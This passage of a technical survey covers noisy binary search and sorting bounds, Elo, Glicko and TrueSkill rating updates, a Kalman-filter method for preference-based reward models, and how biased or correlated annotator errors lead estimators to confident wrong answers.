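where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) is the binary entropy, the uncertainty in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability p. At a 20% flip rate, the gain is 0.28 bits per reply. The true place starts with a probability of 1/n and has to climb close to 1, a gain of log₂ n bits, so the search takes about

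log₂(n) / (1 − H(p))

questions. In information theory, 1 − H(p) is the capacity of a channel that flips each binary digit with probability p, meaning the most information per digit that it can carry reliably. An annotator is such a channel: the correct reply goes in, and what the annotator says comes out. Picking one place out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, so no cleverer choice of questions can bring the average much below this figure if the search is to be almost always right.

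The second column of the table gives this leading term for 1,024 places. The other two columns allow an error of 1%.

| Flip rate | Leading term | Proven bound on the average, 1% error | Binary search with Wald's test at each step, 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | 37 | 50 |
| 20% | 36 | 67 | 83 |
| 30% | 84 | 151 | 225 |
| 40% | 344 | 593 | about 900 |

Raising the annotators' flip rate from 30% to 40% halves their edge over guessing and quadruples the number of questions needed, as it does when a single question is repeated.

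The third column comes from a 1974 theorem by Marat Burnashev and Kamil Zigangirov, which *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) restates. For an allowed error of δ, the average number of questions is at most [log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1−p)/p)] / (1 − H(p)). The last column shows that repeating each question until the reply is reliable is a reasonable method for a list of this size. Its disadvantage grows only in proportion to log log n, where n is the length of the list.

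Gu and Xu also find the exact price of higher confidence. For long lists, the best possible average is close to

(1−δ) log₂(n) / (1−H(p)) + 2 log₂(1/δ) / [(1−2p) log₂((1−p)/p)]

The second term equals the cost of two runs of Wald's test, which is what it takes to check the new essay against the neighbour on each side. With 1,024 places and a 20% flip rate, the two terms come to 36 and 11 questions for an error of 1%. Each further tenfold cut in the error adds about 5.5 questions. (The factor 1 − δ reflects a cheap trick: a system that may fail on 1% of its searches can skip nearly 1% of them and guess.)

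A system that must fix the number of questions in advance needs slightly more of them. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, prove that the leading term stays the same, with an extra term that grows as the square root of log n · log(1/δ). They also show that if the places are not equally likely at the start, the entropy of the starting probabilities replaces log₂ n. For example, if the system is 90% sure that the essay belongs in a particular stretch of 64 of the 1,024 places, the entropy is 6.9 bits instead of 10, and at a 20% flip rate the leading term falls from 36 questions to 25.

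Choosing questions adaptively makes these proofs easy to get wrong. Dereniowski and colleagues found a gap in a 2008 proof by Michael Ben-Or and Avinatan Hassidim. The proof groups questions by their position in the list and treats the errors within each group as independent. Each reply is wrong independently of the others, but it also determines where the next questions fall, so the replies in a group chosen by position are not a random sample.

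### When close comparisons are harder

So far the flip rate has been the same for every comparison. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, annotators make the most mistakes when comparing essays of similar quality, and a search spends most of its time on those comparisons. If the new essay is almost as good as essay 5, the flip rate for that pair may be 49%, and finding the new essay's exact place could take tens of thousands of comparisons.

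Richard Karp and Robert Kleinberg dealt with this in 2007 with a model that needs no flip rate. It assumes only that the new essay's chance of winning a comparison never rises as its opponents get better. The system looks for the point where this chance crosses a target, such as one half, and may miss the target by up to a tolerance ε. Suppose the new essay beats the seven others with probabilities of 95%, 90%, 75%, 55%, 48%, 20% and 5%. The chance crosses one half at place 5, between essays 4 and 5. With a tolerance of ten percentage points, places 4 and 6 are also acceptable, because the chance passes through part of the range from 40% to 60% there too.

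Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, report Karp and Kleinberg's proof that on the order of log(n)/ε² comparisons are necessary and sufficient. The guarantee concerns the chance of winning and only loosely limits the place. If 200 essays in a list of 1,000 are about as good as the new one, the system may put it anywhere among them.

Probabilistic bisection has to be modified in this setting. The system updates as if every comparison favoured one side by at least ε. If many essays are closer to the target than that, its estimate moves around among them and no single place accumulates most of the probability, so a rule that stops only when one does may take far too long. Karp and Kleinberg solved this by making each update smaller than Bayes' rule prescribes. However, Gretta and Price estimate that the constants are so large that the better of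 the two 2007 algorithms beats plain repetition only when n exceeds 10 to the power of 10¹¹.

Gretta and Price keep the full update and use the list of places the search has visited. They prove that if the search runs slightly longer than the capacity bound, a fixed share of those places are acceptable. The method then sorts the list, takes a few evenly spaced entries, and runs a second, less efficient search on them. The leading term in the number of comparisons is again log₂ n divided by a capacity. For a target of one half and a tolerance of ten points, that capacity is the one for a flip rate of 40%, so 1,024 places take about 344 comparisons plus the terms for confidence. In their simulations with that tolerance and a billion places, repetition took 2.3 times as many comparisons as this method.

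The target can also be something other than 50%. For example, a project might want to know how difficult a task can get before annotators' accuracy drops below 90%. For the same small tolerance, finding that point takes about 36% as many labels as finding the 50% point, because labels vary less when nearly all of them are right.

### Hypotheses with no natural order

Often the candidates don't lie along a line. A system might be choosing among 1,024 rules for flagging abusive messages, where each label on a message supports some rules and counts against others. The natural extension of bisection is to ask about the message that most evenly divides the rules, weighted by their current probabilities. But there may be no message that divides them anywhere near evenly. If each rule flags a different single message, every question tests one rule against all the rest, and even with perfect replies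 the search may need 1,023 questions instead of 10.

*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) gives two conditions that rule this out. The first is that, on some mixture of questions, every hypothesis predicts a reasonable balance of "yes" and "no". Nowak measures the worst imbalance by a coherence parameter c*, which is 0 if the balance can be perfect for every hypothesis and close to 1 in the example of the one-message rules. The second is that the questions are "neighborly", meaning that any two are linked by a chain of questions in which only one hypothesis changes its prediction at each step. Together, these conditions serve much the same purpose as an ordering. If most hypotheses predict "yes" at one end of a chain and "no" at the other, they must be almost evenly divided somewhere along it.

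The proof also requires that errors are independent, even when the system repeats a question, and that no question has a flip rate above some limit α below one half. The system updates as if the flip rate were a slightly higher number, β. This caution ensures that the odds against the true hypothesis never rise on average, whatever the system asks. With both conditions met, and with a random choice between neighbouring questions when no even split is available, the probability that the leading hypothesis is wrong after t questions is at most

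N e^(−λt), where λ = min[(1−c*)/2, 1/4] · [1 − β(1−α)/(1−β) − α(1−β)/β]

and N is the number of hypotheses. Rules that flag a message when a weighted sum of its features passes a threshold satisfy both conditions with c* = 0, provided the system can ask about any combination of features. For 1,024 such rules and a flip rate of at most 20%, the best β is one third and λ is 0.05. The bound then guarantees an error of 1% after 231 questions, compared with an average of at most 67 for an ordered list.

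Nowak warns that if the conditions fail, or if none of the rules is correct, the search may choose poor questions and settle on a wrong rule. As a safeguard, he divides the labels into thirds. The system uses one third for the adaptive search and another for randomly chosen messages, then picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on those random messages. It uses the last third to compare the two resulting rules on messages where they disagree. The expected error rate of the final choice is at most √(3/t) above that of the better of the two, where t is the total number of labels. With 3,000 labels, that margin is about three percentage points.

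Dereniowski and colleagues cover a different case without a linear order, in which the candidates form a network. An annotator who sees the wrong candidate names a neighbour that is closer to the right one. The leading term is the same as for a list, whatever the shape of the network.

### Sorting

A system can sort n essays by inserting them one at a time, using a noisy search to place each one. The final order is reliable only if all the searches succeed, so each search's probability of failure, δ, must be well below 1/n. Since log₂(1/δ) is then a little more than log₂ n, each search takes on the order of log n comparisons, and the whole sort takes on the order of n log n. The number of comparisons grows at the same rate when the answers are error-free, because there are n! possible orders and telling them apart takes about n log₂ n bits.

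Repeating every comparison a fixed number of times doesn't make sorting reliable for long lists. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (Wang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2022) points out that this leaves a fixed chance of error in a comparison, however long the list is. Sorting 1,000 essays takes roughly 8,500 comparisons even without errors. With a 20% flip rate, a majority vote of eleven is wrong 1.2% of the time, so about 100 of the 8,500 results would still be wrong. Increasing the repeats in proportion to log n for a list of n items fixes the problem, but raises the total number of comparisons to the order of n log² n.

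The capacity argument gives a lower limit of n log₂(n)/(1 − H(p)) comparisons. At a 10% flip rate, that is 1.88 n log₂ n, while a 2022 algorithm by Wang and colleagues that fixes the number of comparisons in advance needed 6.21 n log₂ n. Gu and Xu closed the gap by proving that

[1/(1−H(p)) + 1/((1−2p) log₂((1−p)/p))] · n log₂ n

comparisons are both necessary and sufficient, up to a factor that approaches 1 as the list grows. At a flip rate of 10%, the constant in brackets is 2.28. It rises to 4.4 at 20% and to 43 at 40%.

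The first term counts the comparisons needed to find the order, and the second counts those needed to check it. Even a system given the correct order would have to compare every pair of neighbours often enough to be wrong with probability below 1/n. The two terms must be added, though it might seem that the same comparisons could serve both purposes. To prove this, Gu and Xu divide the sorted list into blocks of about log n essays. Even if the system could recognise without any comparisons that two essays share a block, finding the right block for every essay would still take almost as many comparisons as the full first term. Those comparisons are all between essays in different blocks, so they cannot determine the order of neighbours within a block.

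Pure insertion doesn't reach this optimum, because it checks two neighbours every time it inserts an essay. Its constant is at least 2.67 at a 10% flip rate. Gu and Xu's algorithm first sorts a small random sample, then uses quick, slightly unreliable searches to assign the other essays to the intervals between sampled ones. It does the checking that takes many comparisons only within those short intervals, and moves the few misassigned essays at the end.

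A constant flip rate is a more serious assumption in sorting than in searching, because sorting requires the system to determine the order of every pair of neighbouring items, and people find those pairs hardest to compare. Getting one pair right with 99.9% probability takes about 8 comparisons at a flip rate of 20%, but about 350 at 45%.

### When repeating a question is useless

All these sorting results assume that a second reply to the same question is new evidence. This assumption fails when errors are persistent, and errors can be persistent in effect when replies are too expensive to repeat. *Optimal Sorting with Persistent Comparison Errors* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of experts who each compare one pair once. *Noisy sorting without resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) uses a football league, in which the result of a match stands even if the weaker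 team won.

As Jamieson and Nowak's argument shows, the exact order is then out of reach. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, prove a limit on how close any algorithm can come. Take two items that are d places apart, and imagine a world in which they have swapped places but all the replies are the same. The system can't distinguish the two worlds. Only 2d − 1 replies change from right to wrong or the reverse, and each change makes the swapped world less likely by a factor of at most p/(1−p). The probability that the system puts the pair in the wrong order is therefore at least

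½ [p/(1−p)]^(2d−1)

At a 20% flip rate, the probability of putting two items in the wrong order is at least 12.5% for neighbours and 0.8% for items two places apart. In a ranking of 1,000 items, the misplacements must add up to at least 62 places on average. The bound on the probability falls exponentially with distance, but a long list offers many chances for a mistake, so no algorithm can keep the worst misplacement in a list of n items below the order of log n with high probability.

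Braverman and Mossel prove that a system can match both limits, up to constant factors, by choosing the ranking that contradicts the fewest replies. With high probability, the misplacements in this ranking total on the order of n, and no item is off by more than the order of log n places. The proof considers a ranking that disagrees with the true one on D pairs. Such a ranking can fit the replies at least as well as the true one only if at least half of the replies about those pairs are wrong, and the probability of that is at most exp(−2D(½ − p)²). Very many rankings are far from the true one, but these probabilities are so small that their sum is still small. The constants are loose, since at a 20% flip rate the proof bounds the average misplacement only at about 100 places.

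Counting wins is a much worse way to find the top item. Braverman and Mossel (2009), in *Sorting from Noisy Information*, note that the best of n items has the most wins with probability only about 1/√n, or roughly 1% for 10,000 items. The items just below it have almost the same expected number of wins, and some will be luckier. The paper also extends the guarantee from yes-or-no comparisons to other independent signals, such as "much better" or "slightly better", as long as each signal favours the true order by a minimum amount on average.

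These guarantees hold even if repeating a comparison always gives the same wrong answer, but errors on different pairs must be largely unrelated. The 2007 proof can be adapted to dependent errors if each reply remains more likely right than wrong by a fixed margin, whatever the other replies were. Annotators who overrate long essays violate this condition because they get many comparisons involving the same long essay wrong together, and that essay may be ranked far above its true place.

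Finding the ranking with the fewest contradictions is also slow. Braverman and Mossel's algorithm needs only on the order of n log n comparisons, but Geissmann and colleagues calculate an upper bound on its running time of n raised to a power of about 110,525/(1−2p)⁴, where p is the flip rate. At a 20% flip rate, that exponent is more than 850,000. Their 2025 algorithm, RiffleSort, gives the same kind of guarantee in time on the order of n log n, the same order as sorting without errors. It inserts items in batches that double in size and repairs the order after each batch. To get more evidence about where an item belongs, it compares the item with others nearby, because repeating an old comparison would give the same answer.

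RiffleSort requires a flip rate below 1/4 if all pairs have the same rate. If the rates vary and some may be close to zero, the limit drops to 1/11. This limit excludes comparisons between nearly equal items, which people find hardest. Geissmann and colleagues leave open whether an equally fast algorithm exists for every flip rate below 1/2.

Choosing the comparisons also matters. *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* (2017) proves that when a system receives N comparisons of randomly drawn pairs from a list of n items, the worst misplacement is at most on the order of (n²/N) · log n · log log n. If N is only on the order of n log n, this bound exceeds the length of the list and guarantees nothing. Braverman and Mossel use the same number of comparisons, but choose them one after another, and keep every item within the order of log n places of its true position.

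## Ratings and reward estimates that are updated after every label

Many systems keep a numerical score for each item, revise it after every label and use the current scores while they continue to learn, whereas a sorting algorithm stops once it has an order. For example, a film recommender may estimate how much a viewer likes horror films and revise that estimate whenever she rates one. Her taste may change over the years, so her old ratings slowly go out of date.

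A filter updates an estimate after each new label. It stores the estimate and a variance, which describes how far off the estimate is likely to be. *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (Duffield, Power and Rimella, 2023) divides each update into two steps. In the "assimilate" step, the filter combines its estimate with the new label, which it can then discard. In the "propagate" step, it carries the result forward to the time of the next label and raises the variance, because the true value may have changed in between.

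### The Kalman filter

The best-known filter is named after the engineer Rudolf Kalman. Suppose the current estimate m has an error variance of P, and a new rating y is the true value plus independent noise of variance r. The filter moves the estimate some fraction G of the way towards the rating:

new estimate = m + G(y − m)

The error of the new estimate is (1−G) times the old error plus G times the rating's noise, so its variance is (1−G)²P + G²r. This is smallest when

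G = P/(P + r)

which leaves a variance of (1−G)P, or Pr/(P + r). The fraction G is the Kalman gain. It is close to 1 if the filter knows little compared with what the rating can tell it, and close to 0 if the filter is already much more accurate than a single rating.

Suppose the recommender's estimate starts at three stars with a variance of 1, and the noise in ratings also has a variance of 1. If the viewer gives a film five stars, the gain is 1/2, so the estimate rises to four and its variance falls to 0.5. A second five-star rating has a gain of 1/3 and raises the estimate to 4.33.

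The filter's variance depends on the number of ratings and their assumed noise level, but not on their values. If every rating is half a star too high, the estimate ends up half a star too high, and the variance is the same as it would be with unbiased ratings.

### Fixed and drifting targets

If the viewer's taste never changes, each rating with noise variance r adds 1/r to the inverse of the estimate's variance. After n ratings, that variance is close to r/n, and the estimate is close to a plain average of the ratings.

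Now suppose her taste takes a random step of variance q between ratings. The propagate step adds q to the variance each time. The variance stops changing when this increase cancels the reduction from a rating, so that

P = Pr/(P + r) + q

This simplifies to P² − qP − qr = 0, and the positive solution is

P = [q + √(q² + 4qr)]/2

That is the variance just before each rating. With q = 0.01 and r = 1, it settles at 0.105, and each rating then lowers it to 0.095. The table shows the standard deviation after each rating for a filter that starts with a variance of 1.

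| Ratings so far | Fixed taste | Drifting taste |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.31 |

After about twenty ratings, the filter for the drifting taste has practically stopped improving. Its gain stays at 0.095, and its estimate is about as accurate as an average of ten or eleven ratings of an unchanging taste. Better ratings help less than they would if the taste were fixed. Cutting r to a quarter lowers the estimate's standard deviation from 0.31 to 0.21, whereas it would fall by half with a fixed taste.

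A filter that uses the wrong drift rate can badly understate its error. If it is built for a fixed taste but the viewer's taste drifts at this rate, its calculated standard deviation after 100 ratings is 0.10, while its typical error is about 0.6 and growing. Duffield and colleagues make this objection to rating models with fixed skills, in which the uncertainty about a long-serving player shrinks to almost nothing. Allowing for drift when the taste never changes is a milder mistake. A filter that keeps its gain at 0.095 in that case has a typical error that stays at 0.22 however many ratings it receives.

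### Elo ratings

Arpad Elo's rating system for chess works on comparisons, and public leaderboards of language models have borrowed it. After each match, the winner gains

K × (1 − predicted probability of that win)

and the loser drops by the same amount. On the chess scale, 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1, and K is 10, 20 or 40 depending on the player's experience. A player rated 200 points above an opponent has a predicted chance of 76%. With K = 20, she gains 4.8 points for a win and drops 15.2 for a loss. If 76% is her true chance, these average out to zero.

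Elo's rule follows from the Bradley–Terry model. With scores measured in log-odds, where one unit is 174 chess points, the log-likelihood of A beating B is ln σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Its slope is 1 − σ(s_A − s_B) with respect to s_A and the negative of that with respect to s_B. Elo's rule changes each score by its slope times a fixed step η, which is 0.115 when K = 20. This is stochastic gradient ascent on the log-likelihood, using one observation at a time. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, shows that this equivalence is exact only with the logistic function σ. It is approximate with the normal curve, which Elo used in his book.

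Because the step never shrinks, the ratings never settle. The simplest case is an item that always meets opponents of known strength equal to its own. Approximating σ by a straight line near zero gives these figures:

| K | Matches needed to halve an initial error | Lasting standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 | 30 |
| 20 | 24 | 42 |
| 40 | 12 | 60 |

A larger K corrects errors sooner but leaves more noise. In many competitions, the ratings don't get past the early phase. Szczecinski examined six years of FIFA's men's football ranking and found that the ratings of the vast majority of national teams had not converged. He also recommends separate formulas for ranking and prediction, because noisy ratings need a correction before they can give good probabilities.

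If strengths drift, though, a fixed step is sensible, because the Kalman gain also settles at a constant. In the simple case above, a given K is about right for a player whose strength typically moves by K/2 points between matches. Chatbot responses in a stored dataset don't change, so a fixed step reduces accuracy for no benefit when ranking them.

### Steps that shrink

In 1951 Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro gave conditions under which a procedure of this kind reaches a fixed target despite noise. The step sizes must add up to infinity, so that the procedure can reach the target from any starting point, but their squares must have a finite sum, so that the accumulated noise stays bounded and eventually dies away. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both conditions, while a constant step meets only the first.

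Steps can also shrink too fast. *LigBench* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas generated by language models, uses Elo updates in which each step is a constant fraction of the one before, so the steps have a finite sum. If the first is 0.2 and each is 10% smaller than the last, a score can never move more than 2 units, however many labels arrive. *LigBench* includes a proof sketch that the scores converge, which is correct, but they would converge even if the labels were random. The sketch also concludes that they converge to the true scores, which doesn't follow. A score may start too far from its true value for the steps to reach it, and later labels carry too little weight to cancel the noise in the early ones.

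Estimates may still converge slowly when the step sizes meet the Robbins–Monro conditions. With evenly matched opponents and steps of 1/t, where t counts the labels, each label removes about 1/(4t) of the remaining error. Each halving of that error therefore takes sixteen times as many labels. Steps of 4/t would avoid this, but the right multiplier depends on how evenly matched the opponents are, which isn't known in advance.

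### Averaging the ratings

A system can avoid choosing a step-size schedule by keeping the step fixed and reporting each item's average rating over time. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, prove how well this works. They assume that n items have fixed true scores between −M and M in log-odds, that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the system draws each pair at random from a fixed distribution. They also cap the ratings at ±M, which real systems rarely do.

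The system ignores an initial stretch of labels, whose length is on the order of e^(2M) log n/(ηλ), and averages the ratings over the next t labels. With high probability, the mean squared error per item is then at most on the order of

[e^(4M)/(λn)] · [η + (log n)²/(λt)]

where λ measures how well the pairings connect the items. The term with t in it shrinks as labels accumulate. The term η remains, because the average rating is biased.

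The bias arises because σ flattens at high and low scores. When a strong item's rating varies around its true value, increases raise its predicted chance of winning by less than decreases lower it. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti show that, without the cap, each item's average predicted win rate is still exactly right in the long run, so the average gap between ratings must be slightly too wide.

In practice this bias can be small. For example, if an item is truly 200 points better than an opponent whose rating is known, and K = 20, its estimated lead averages about 203 points. The item's latest rating has a standard deviation of about 42 points, and the average of its ratings over 1,000 comparisons has a standard deviation of about 13. The 3-point bias exceeds the random error in the average only after tens of thousands of comparisons.

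To remove the bias as well, the system must use a smaller step when it expects more labels. If η is on the order of (log n)²/(λt), the whole bound falls as 1/t, up to logarithmic factors. When the pairings are well connected, this matches the proven rates of methods that store every comparison and fit all the scores together. The bound is too loose for planning how many labels to collect, since e^(4M) is about 55 for M = 1 and 3,000 for M = 2.

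The 2024 theorem requires fixed scores. In *Matrix concentration inequalities for time-inhomogeneous Markov chains*, Zanetti (2026) extends the analysis to changing scores and concludes that Elo ratings can track them if the scores change slowly enough.

### How the choice of pairs sets the speed

The quantity λ is the spectral gap, the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the pairing probabilities. If every pair is equally likely, λ is about 2/n. If the items fall into two groups that are never compared with each other, λ is zero, and no number of labels is enough to determine which group is better.

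Between these extremes, a few pairs may provide all the information about how one group compares with the other. Suppose there are twenty English essays and twenty French ones, and bilingual annotators can compare only one pair across the two languages. Including all the pairs within each language, there are 381 permitted pairs. If the system draws them evenly, 20,000 labels include only about 52 comparisons between the languages, and everything it learns about their relative quality comes from those 52.

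Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti simulate this layout with two groups of twenty. They compare drawing pairs with equal probability to drawing them with probabilities chosen to make λ as large as possible. The optimised schedule uses the linking pair far more often, and its error falls much faster. In theory, with k linking pairs, equal probabilities require on the order of n³/k labels, while the optimised schedule requires on the order of n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

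The same simulations show when collecting several labels in one round helps. If each item can appear only once per round and there is one linking pair, a round provides at most one comparison between the groups. The parallel schedule then needs almost as many rounds as the optimised sequential schedule needs labels, and it uses more than ten times as many labels in total. With twenty linking pairs, it needs far fewer rounds for about the same number of labels.

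These results cover schedules that the system fixes in advance. Elo can fail when the system instead chooses pairs by their current ratings. In *TSSort*, Hees, Adrian and colleagues (2011) used Elo to sort lists of numbers by comparing items with similar ratings, and it failed to sort them even when every comparison was correct. Every item starts at 1,000, so after one comparison each, the items sit in two clumps just above and below 1,000. When two items in the upper clump meet, the loser drops back to 1,000, and the system repeats many comparisons to little effect.

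### Glicko and TrueSkill

Elo's rule treats a rating based on two matches the same as one based on two thousand. Mark Glickman's Glicko system (1999) and TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for online games in 2006, give each item a variance as well as a score. When the opponent's rating is known, a Kalman-style update for Bradley–Terry comparisons is

new variance = P/[1 + P·p(1−p)]

new score = old score + new variance × (result − p)

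where p is the predicted chance of a win and the result is 1 or 0. The variance has taken the place of Elo's fixed step.

A newcomer whose rating has a standard deviation of 174 points gains 69 points for beating an evenly matched opponent. An established player with a standard deviation of 39 points gains only 4 for the same win. Elo's rule with K = 20 gives both players 10. Glicko also raises a player's variance between matches, so the rating of someone returning after a long break changes quickly again. The original TrueSkill assumed fixed skills, and later versions let them change over time.

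Hees and colleagues tested TrueSkill on the same sorting task, with lists of up to 512 numbers and a 10% flip rate. It handled the errors well and approached the right order sooner than merge sort or quicksort. The best rule for choosing pairs compared neighbours whose likely ranges overlapped most, with a preference for wide ranges. But they found no natural stopping rule, so they stopped after n log₂ n comparisons. Gu and Xu prove that finding the exact order of a long list at this flip rate requires more than twice as many comparisons, so the result is only approximate.

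Both systems represent their estimate of an item's strength as a Gaussian, or bell curve, which is symmetric and has a single peak. The true posterior may have a different shape. If a new item wins its first ten comparisons against average opponents, the labels almost rule out that it is weak but barely limit how strong it could be. The posterior therefore has a long upper tail that no Gaussian can reproduce. TrueSkill uses the cumulative normal curve in place of σ, which gives exact formulas for the mean and variance after a match, but it then replaces the lopsided posterior with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance.

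Treating each item separately causes another error, which Duffield and colleagues call near-universal in rating systems. Suppose annotators have compared the French essays with one another thousands of times, and the French essay in the linking pair turns out to be much better than its English counterpart. Every French essay's rating should rise, because the earlier comparisons show how the others compare with that one. A system that keeps a separate variance for each essay raises only the one in the linking pair, and later comparisons with other French essays may pull it back down.

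Tracking every correlation between n items would take on the order of n² numbers. Duffield and colleagues also test methods that represent each item's posterior with a set of sampled values or a grid of possible scores. These methods can represent a lopsided posterior but require more computation, and they still treat the items separately.

### A Kalman filter for a reward model

A reward model calculates every score from the same parameters, so a single label can change the scores of many items. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes PreferenceEKF, a method that applies a filter to these parameters. EKF stands for extended Kalman filter, which approximates a curved relationship with its tangent line at the current estimate.

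The filter needs a covariance matrix, which records how uncertain each parameter is and how the uncertainties are related. For a small network with 5,000 parameters, that matrix would have 25 million entries. PreferenceEKF avoids this by working in only 200 directions:

1. Train the network briefly on eight labelled comparisons and record how its parameters move.
2. Find the 200 directions that account for most of that movement. Only changes along these directions are possible from now on.
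3. Start with a Gaussian belief about how far to move in each direction.
4. Choose a pair of robot movements to compare, either at random or by how much information the label should provide.
5. Add a little variance for drift, predict the label with the Bradley–Terry model, and update the belief by the Kalman rule.
6. Discard the label and return to step 4.

The size of each update depends on how sensitive the prediction is to the parameters, and this sensitivity is greatest when the prediction is near 50%. Zhou and Biyik point out that a label has little effect when the model is already confident about it. This protects the model against flipped labels, but it also makes confident mistakes slow to correct. The method assumes a constant noise variance of 0.07, while the true variance of a yes-or-no label is p(1−p), where p is the probability of a yes. If a single score gap has a variance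 of 1 and the prediction is 99%, a label that contradicts the prediction moves the gap by only about 0.14 log-odds. With the true variance, the gap would move by nearly 1.

Zhou and Biyik tested the method on twelve simulated control tasks, including running robots, a robotic hand and mazes. Synthetic annotators followed the Bradley–Terry model and gave the wrong label in roughly 5–15% of comparisons. Each method started with eight labels and then received sixty more.

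PreferenceEKF predicted unseen labels significantly better than three of the four methods it was compared with, including an ensemble of five networks. It did about as well as the fourth, which samples possible values for the network's last layer, but took 12 minutes per run instead of 780. It was faster largely because it uses each label once, while the other methods go back over all the labels so far.

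PreferenceEKF did slightly better with pairs chosen to be informative than with random pairs, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Choosing pairs this way helped the ensemble much more. A better reward model did not lead to a better policy, since policies trained on the different methods' reward models performed about equally well.

The results also depended on noise settings chosen by hand. If the initial variance was too large and the assumed label noise too small, the predictions improved over the first few labels and then steadily got worse. With the opposite settings, they barely improved. A system that learns from real annotators would have to estimate the label noise from its data.

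When Zhou and Biyik switched to crowd-sourced labels, none of the five methods predicted the labels well, and none did better with chosen pairs than with random ones. They suggest that the annotators had different preferences, which a single-peaked Gaussian cannot represent. They describe PreferenceEKF as a method for learning from one annotator.

The Gaussian probably doesn't fully explain the failure, because the ensemble also failed and doesn't assume a single peak. All five methods fit one reward function to all annotators. If 60% of annotators prefer a fast robot and 40% a steady one, a single reward function can at best predict a 60–40 split, and more labels only make the system more certain of that compromise. A filter that could represent several peaks would still need a separate reward function for each group. The crowd-sourced labels may also have contained more mistakes than the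 synthetic ones, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

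## Proofs about biased feedback: convergence to a wrong answer

A system that applies Bayes' rule correctly can still become certain of something false if it misjudges how accurate its annotators are. Suppose it assumes they are 80% accurate, so each label moves the log-odds by ln 4, or 1.39, but on one kind of item they are right only 40% of the time. If such an item gets fifty labels, twenty right and thirty wrong, the ten extra wrong labels lead the system to put the odds against the truth at 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one.

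If the annotators are right 60% of the time, the right answer leads by ten instead, and the system is equally confident of the truth. That is much too confident, because the correct odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, but the log-odds still drift towards the truth.

This system assumes that annotators err equally often in both directions, so in the long run it goes wrong only if most of them are wrong. With other assumptions, a system can reach a false verdict even when most annotators are right. Suppose it assumes that annotators approve 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, so that each approval adds 0.59 and each rejection subtracts 1.61, as calculated earlier. If the real annotators are stricter, and approve 70% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, the average change for a correct answer is 0.7 × 0.59 − 0.3 × 1.61, or −0.07. The system therefore eventually rejects the correct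 answer, although a majority vote would have accepted it.

### Errors that all annotators share

Now suppose the system is given its annotators' accuracy, but something, such as a doctored photograph or a popular myth, occasionally misleads all of them at once. Each annotator is right with probability a on ordinary items and wrong with probability a on misleading ones, which make up a share c of all items. The system can't distinguish the misleading items from the ordinary ones.

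If "yes" leads by d labels and all errors are independent, the odds of "yes" are R = [a/(1−a)]^d. But there are two ways to get a lead for "yes": the true answer is "yes" and the item is ordinary, or the true answer is "no" and the item is misleading. With both possibilities included, the odds of "yes" are

[(1−c)R + c] / [(1−c) + cR]

As the lead grows, R grows without limit, and these odds approach (1−c)/c. The table shows the result for annotators with 80% accuracy when 5% of items are misleading.

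| Lead for "yes" | Odds if all errors are independent | Odds if 5% of items are misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 16 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 64 | 14.7 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 18.7 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 19.0 |

The crowd favours the wrong answer on 5% of items, so no number of labels can raise the odds of a correct answer above 19 to 1. Even unlimited labels reveal only which answer the crowd favours. A system that ignores this shared error also cannot get its error rate below 5%, but the odds it reports keep rising as it receives more labels.

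The floor disappears if misleading items produce a different pattern of votes. If annotators are wrong 70% of the time on misleading items and right 80% of the time on ordinary ones, a 70–30 split suggests a misleading item and an 80–20 split suggests an ordinary one. The system could then reverse its answer on the misleading items, but it would need several hundred labels per item and accurate knowledge of both rates.

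The error in averaged ratings has a similar floor. Suppose each rating is the true value plus a shared error with variance b² and the annotator's own error with variance s². The average of n ratings then has an error variance of b² + s²/n. If b is 0.3 stars and s is 1 star, the average of a hundred ratings has a typical error of 0.32 stars, and the average of a million has one of 0.30. However many of these ratings are averaged, the result is no more accurate than the average of about eleven ratings with no shared error. Persistent errors in sorting do less damage because errors on different pairs are unrelated and partly cancel.

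Labels from a second crowd can help even when more labels from the first would not. If both crowds lean towards "yes" and the causes of their errors are unrelated, the odds that "yes" is right rise to 19 × 19, or 361 to 1.

### Berk's theorem

In 1966 Robert Berk proved a general result about which hypotheses the posterior concentrates on when all of them may be wrong. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* restates it for a finite set of hypotheses. Let p*(x) be the true probability of label x, and p_θ(x) its probability under hypothesis θ. If the labels are independent draws from p* and no hypothesis rules out a label that can occur, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p*‖p_θ).

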